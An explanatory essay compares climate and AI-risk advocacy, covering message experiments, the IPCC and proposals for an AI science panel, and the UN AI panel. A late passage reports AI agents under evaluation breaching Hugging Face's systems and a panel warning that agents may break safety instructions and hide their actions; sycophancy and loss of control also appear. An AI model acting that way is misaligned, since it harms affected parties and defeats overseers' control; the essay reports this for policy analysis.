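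In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. These limits refer to an average over decades, because natural cycles make single years hotter or cooler. The damage grows with every fraction of a degree, and different parts of the climate system have different thresholds, so 1.5°C is not a boundary between safety and disaster.

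*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, says that the 1.5°C target focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to, but that many people came to see it as a cliff edge. Then 2024 became the first full calendar year above 1.5°C. The World Meteorological Organization put that year at about 1.55°C, while long-term warming was still nearer 1.4°C. *Within Bounds*, a Green Screen Coalition statement on AI's environmental impact signed by more than 100 groups, said that the limit "was surpassed across the entire year", which a reader could easily take to mean that the Paris target was lost. Campaigners had to explain that it was not, and switched to the slogan that every fraction of a degree matters.

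The episode was awkward, but it didn't obviously reduce public concern about climate change, at least in the United States, where Gallup found in 2026 that concern was near its high point.

AI campaigners also use numbers that could fail in this way. The most vulnerable are predicted dates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, has a year in its title, and if that year passes quietly, few critics will remember that its authors were uncertain about timing. A probability is harder to refute. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years also gives a 90% chance of survival, so survival would be only weak evidence against the estimate, though many people would probably still remember it as a failed prophecy.

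Like temperature targets, which Newman calls partly arbitrary, legal limits on computing power or model size are partly arbitrary too, and a company might build a dangerous model below the limit. But Newman allows one exception, the point at which AI could escape human control, which could be a real cliff edge, although nobody knows where it is. "Every fraction matters" is therefore a safe replacement slogan for the climate but could mislead people about AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests arguing less about dates and looking for preparations that would help whichever forecast proves right.

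### When adaptation looked like surrender

Some climate advocates also refused to discuss living with the warming they could not prevent. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, adaptation had by then been neglected for years in favor of cutting emissions, and it is still underfunded. Researchers noticed the problem at the time. In 2007 Roger Pielke and three colleagues published a commentary in Nature titled "Lifting the taboo on adaptation".

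The essay argues that AI safety risks making the same mistake, because work on controlling and regulating models may crowd out other responses. It cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that restricting which systems companies build becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They want society to prepare as well, so that advanced AI does less damage when it spreads. The case for preparing is strong for cyberattacks, fraud and job losses but weaker for loss of control, because secure computer systems might make an AI takeover harder, but nobody can adapt after extinction. Advocates who fear extinction most therefore have a better reason to put prevention first than Gore had in 1992, but that doesn't justify neglecting defences that would help in either case.

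### What experiments on climate messages found

The largest test of climate messages gives some support to both sides. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries for *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). One intervention presented the effects of climate change in the gloomy style of much news coverage. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also offered people a tedious number-checking task and paid for a tree for each page completed. None of the interventions, whether gloomy, hopeful or neutral, made people do more of the task, and several made them do less.

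The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) covers an experiment in which 31,324 Americans each received one of 17 short climate interventions. *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy*, which examines the emotions behind the results, found that both positive and negative emotions encouraged people to act, especially anger, guilt, sadness and hope, so the Stanford Daily's headline is too simple. On this evidence, Erik Hoel's call for panic and outrage is about half right, since outrage is a form of anger.

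Even outrage may do more to spread a message than to make people act. According to Waldron, Stefan Leach and colleagues found that moral outrage predicted how widely online petitions spread but not how many signatures they received.

### Which AI warnings make people act?

The closest thing to a direct test for AI is a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, reports the results. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of mobilising power, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

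The index appears to give the strongest theme a score of 100 and place the others relative to it, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. Extinction came well behind, but the index does not measure how many more people environmental harms would bring to a meeting. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more likely to act on harms that were happening now or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

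Existential risk also ranked last of six themes in an American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages, three per theme, on 1,063 people. Respondents repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children scored highest overall, and existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. It also records what people expect to move them, not what they then do. In the study's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely linked the threat with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

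Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. A large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic results. The third explanation is more convincing, but nuclear war is a difficult case for it. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, with moving public opinion. They reply that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, while nobody has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

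### Is the public tired of AI warnings?

There is no direct evidence yet that repeated warnings about AI have worn the public out. To find it, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and show that those who heard more warnings came to respond less.

The LessWrong essay cites a fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. But Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic, and their paper describes this concern as steady at around 60% in various polls, though it notes that some surveys show declining worry about AI harms. Even a real fall might have causes other than exhaustion, such as people finding chatbots useful.

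More recent polls mostly show worry rising. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings that month. Those warnings also preceded the surge of sign-ups to PauseAI UK, which suggests that the public has not stopped listening.

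Low priority explains inaction better than fatigue does. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and offers readers seven projects to help with. Newman gave similar advice three years earlier.

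### The case for putting extinction first

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, loudly and often. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners treat the belief as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious. His evidence is his experience in conversation rather than a trial, but honesty is also a reason in itself to speak openly. An advocate who talks about jobs while privately fearing extinction risks looking deceptive when the real motive comes out.

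Plain warnings have worked on some audiences. The LessWrong essay opposes leading with extinction in public campaigns, but it credits the advocacy group ControlAI with winning the backing of more than a hundred British parliamentarians that way. Such warnings also don't seem to distract people from present harms. Neuroscience News reports that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States and found that stories of existential risk did not reduce concern about problems such as bias and misinformation.

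One campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI Global used to favour recruiting people through other issues, expecting them to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. The approach failed. The organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns on copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does, including protests about narrower issues, such as Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments.

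This is one organisation's experience, and artists who want payment for their work may have no interest in a pause. But it exposes a gap in the trials. Local harms can mobilise people. According to the LessWrong essay, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres. Most of them want to stop a data centre from being built, and nobody has shown that many would go on to campaign for a treaty on superintelligence.

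### Can one reading settle it?

Before it ran its own message tests, Social Change Lab acknowledged in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that the project could fail because messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise anyone outside them. A trial measures the average response to one reading, usually within minutes. But a movement can grow from a small minority who respond strongly, and a message that doesn't move most people might still be the best way to find them. Over years of campaigning, friends, news events and trusted leaders could also strengthen or weaken a warning's effect.

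Longer exposure to grim facts did not seem to paralyse people at a series of British climate events in 2026. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) studied screenings of a 50-minute film of expert warnings, usually followed by discussion. The share of the audience extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%, and 87% felt more motivated to act. Among people surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. However, most of the audience was already worried, and those who stayed longest may have been the keenest. The organisers also tried to balance urgency with hope, so the results cannot isolate the effect of alarm.

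Campaigners could learn more by testing their own appeals. Extinction Rebellion ran a randomised trial of social media messages with researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE), which according to LSE reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. An AI group could randomly vary whether its advertisements lead with extinction, jobs or children, then count how many of the people recruited by each version are still turning up a year later.

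## Does AI need a scientific panel like the IPCC?

Climate campaigners can cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments and produces reports whose summaries almost every government has approved. AI campaigners have open letters, surveys of researchers and warnings from company executives, which are easier to dismiss. Several AI industry leaders have proposed a similar panel for AI to fill this gap. Whether it would work depends partly on where the IPCC gets its authority.

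### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC (2024), it has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published research, and thousands of other experts review their drafts. The scientists use standard terms to show how certain they are of each finding. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. The reports set out options without telling governments which to choose.

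*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Governments approve the outline, comment on drafts, and then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole.

De Pryck observed several of these sessions and describes them in *Governmental Approval*. The authors sit on a podium and answer delegates' requests for changes. If a few delegates object to a sentence, they settle it with the authors in a corner of the room. If many object, two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, chair a separate meeting that can last for days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. Governments can't easily force a change on the authors, but they can agree to delete the sentence.

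### What government approval achieves and costs

De Pryck considers this procedure one of the main reasons policymakers see the IPCC as legitimate. A government that has approved a sentence is not supposed to dispute it later in treaty talks, and civil society groups have used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. The Sixth Assessment, completed in March 2023, supplied the science for the first global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The reports have influenced national policy too. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C, British ministers asked their advisers to review the emissions target, the first step towards the net zero law.

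But agreement on the science has not been enough to cut emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the IPCC's first report in 1990. Approving a summary also does not commit a government to act on it. The first Trump administration approved the 1.5°C summary, then had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

Government approval can also weaken the text. Before the Paris Agreement, governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both were relevant to the negotiations. Some scientists complained that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. A paragraph on climate justice stayed in only after its authors threatened to resign.

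Governments also control the timetable, and they have not agreed on one for the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed for the sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted all three working group reports in time for the second global stocktake in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia wanted at least one to come later. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) adds China to this group, which argued that more time would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part.

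The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting before governments had agreed on a schedule or a budget. The American withdrawal from the IPCC had already strained its finances, as Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the schedule until their next in-person meeting. Skea had warned that the reports could be ready in 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026, so at least some will probably miss the stocktake. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that countries may then have to plan without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed.

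### The proposal for an IPCC for AI

The best-known proposal is *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in the Financial Times on 19 October 2023 by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was, how fast it was developing and where the main risks lay. They wanted to correct this before governments rushed into "over-regulating".

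Suleyman and Schmidt's International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would regularly report which models existed, what they could do, who was using them and how the models might develop over the next three years. It would track technical and policy solutions and give companies a trusted body to report to. Like the IPCC, it would do no primary research. It would also make no policy proposals, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would protect it from conflicts of interest.

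The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published a fuller version on 27 October, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among its seven authors. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) limited the panel to safety and security and gave it the extra task of developing international benchmarks for AI progress. The panel would have stable funding and no power to regulate.

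Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar call that month. He told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He saw a body like the IPCC as only a first step. He also hoped for a counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, to do safety research, and eventually one to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He added that no existing institution was "directly applicable" to AI.

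Suleyman and Schmidt wanted IPAIS "staffed and led by computer scientists and researchers rather than political appointees or diplomats", and wrote that it would work like the IPCC. Scientists do write the IPCC's reports, but diplomats approve the summaries that politicians read, and much of the IPCC's authority comes from that approval. IPAIS would have worked faster and been harder for governments to censor, but a government that disliked its findings could have ignored them more easily.

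### Does the model suit AI?

A report that takes five years would describe AI models no longer in use. A panel can publish every year, but probably not if nearly 200 governments must approve the text. Pouget and colleagues, who drew on a workshop that Carnegie and Oxford University held in July 2024, concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every country. They recommended two coordinated reports. Under the UN, scientists and governments would write a broad assessment of AI together over several years, much as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Another organisation would host this report, and governments would do little more than endorse its list of questions.

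This division is sensible. The deadlock over the IPCC's timetable would do less damage if a second report on the most urgent questions did not need every government's consent. But the two reports might disagree, and each government could then cite the one it preferred. Pouget and colleagues thought that if the world could have only one report, a UN-led scientific one would probably be the most viable.

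Access to evidence may be a harder problem than speed. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the best data on frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. Suleyman and colleagues hoped that companies would share it with a panel that protected their intellectual property. A company could still hold back whatever made it look bad. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies and remove commercial secrets before publication. They noted that requiring companies to report, while giving some legal protection to those that do so honestly, could encourage accuracy. Such a requirement would take legislation, so a panel with no legal powers depends on governments to obtain the evidence.

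Experts also disagree about AI far more than about warming, and critics of AI safety campaigners have already used this disagreement against their protests. It is less of a problem for a panel, because the IPCC did not begin with full agreement either. Its 1990 report said that the warming seen so far could be largely natural, and it did not find until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence". But the greenhouse effect was well understood by then, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what more capable systems will do. An AI panel can usefully report where experts disagree and why, but it may not reach a consensus as the IPCC did.

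James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank that has long opposed climate regulation, fears that an IPCC for AI would create a false consensus. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the IPCC had been widely criticized for pessimism and for playing down uncertainty, that bodies like it pressure scientists to conform, and that creating one for AI would be a "historic mistake". But Pouget and colleagues note that the IPCC has also been accused of excessive optimism for the sake of political compromise. Broughel's point about conformity applies more strongly to AI than to climate science, because a consensus on AI formed too early is more likely to be wrong. A panel could reduce this danger by publishing dissenting views.

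Norman Lewis, a fellow of the think tank MCC Brussels, objected to the people making the proposal. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, he called the IPCC a "debate-ender" and argued that an AI version would move decisions from the public to officials and big technology companies. In his view, the experts who spread alarm would profit from it, since rules such as licensing would protect existing companies from competition. But Lewis wrongly described IPAIS as a regulator, and a body that only publishes assessments would do little to keep out competitors.

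Company leaders could benefit more from delay. If politicians must understand AI before they regulate it, a panel gives them a reason to wait for its next report. Fossil fuel companies once used calls for more research in much the same way. Nothing shows that Suleyman or Schmidt intended to cause delay, and Hassabis explicitly warned against it. Governments can avoid it by regulating on the evidence they have while a panel collects more.

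### What governments built

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, led the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Bengio described the full report in a UK government press release as the work of independent experts. A second edition followed in February 2026.

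Bengio's report is the closest thing to IPAIS so far. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on the interim version, but Bengio had the final say over the text. The Irish representative recorded a dissent, finding the tone "excessively negative". The report used only published sources and had no way to include companies' confidential data.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which has 40 expert members. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have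 paired a council of 40 states with a committee of 15 to 20 experts, but the resolution did not create such a council.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

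| Body | Scope | Who approves the text | Speed | Access to company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Climate science, effects and responses | Governments, line by line for summaries | Five to seven years | Little need; uses published research |
| IPAIS (proposed) | AI capabilities and safety risks | Its scientists | Regular, with no fixed interval | Voluntary sharing, with trade secrets protected |
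| *International AI Safety Report* | Risks of advanced, general-purpose AI | The chair, after comments from governments | About yearly | None; published sources only |
| UN AI panel | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Its 40 members | Yearly, plus short briefs | No special access; uses existing research |

The UN AI panel differs from both reports that Pouget and colleagues recommended. It is as broad as the UN report they proposed, but scientists run it without government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a broad report without government approval might both dilute the material on risk and lose the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings.

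The warning about dilution has not come true so far. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven subjects, including health, the economy and human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for the science on AI to be settled may act too late.

The panel's first short brief, in September, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the obvious lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety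 instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. The brief came out within months of the incident, a speed that the IPCC's procedures would hardly allow.

The panel's legitimacy is less secure. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against it. Government approval of the panel's text might not have won US support, since the United States has also left the IPCC. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, and Oweke doubts that the panel can keep them free of their employers' influence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has yet to explain what it means by independence or how it will secure it. The IPCC's member governments set its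 rules on conflicts of interest and review, but the UN AI panel must write its own. Britain has urged the panel to publish those rules.

### Does the panel name who is responsible?

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the panel's preliminary report blames machines for what people do. He traces the problem to the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but the panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning people. The panel also writes that chatbots "developed sycophancy", where Salvaggio would say that companies trained models in a way that encouraged flattery and then released them. He considers the IPCC a better example because it says plainly that human activity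 causes global warming.

He is right about the wording, which matters because a regulator can give orders to a company but not to a chatbot. But he gives the IPCC too much credit. "Human activity" does not name anyone in particular, and De Pryck describes oil-producing countries resisting even the term "fossil fuel" in report outlines. A panel that does not need government approval should find it easier to name those responsible. The September brief partly did this by discussing training methods and neglected security. However, developers do not fully control what their models learn, so a report can accurately describe what a system does as long as it also says who built and released it.

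### China's place in any agreement

The climate campaigner's essay *Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI advocates against writing China off. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in 2014, after American opponents of climate policy had long argued that cuts at home were pointless while China's emissions grew. The joint announcement helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later, and China now installs more than half of the world's new solar and wind power.

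The parallel has limits, because China profits from selling solar panels but has no such commercial reason to restrain AI. Its enthusiasm for clean energy also hasn't stopped it from helping to hold up the IPCC's timetable. Its representative asked the UN panel to treat building up countries' AI capacity as a "core issue", which suggests more concern about access than about catastrophe. Still, China voted for the panel, and Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment describe Chinese technology and policy circles as sceptical of a slowdown rather than firmly against it, despite official pushback. Advocates therefore have reason to keep talking to China, and the UN panel gives them a place to do so, which a network of Western safety institutes would not.

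### Has any of this changed policy?

So far, reports from the UN AI panel and Bengio have informed talks, but no binding international rule on frontier AI has followed from them. The panel presented its preliminary findings to governments in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva. Hassabis had grown less hopeful by February 2025, when an AI summit in Paris ended inconclusively. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules work only if most nations agree to them, and he gave climate as an example of how hard such agreement is to reach.

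The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, is trying to use the evidence to help governments reach an agreement. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", and called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

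Guterres cannot force anyone to negotiate, and the American government has preferred a looser approach. In September, President Donald Trump convened technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The panel's first full report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres has given governments.
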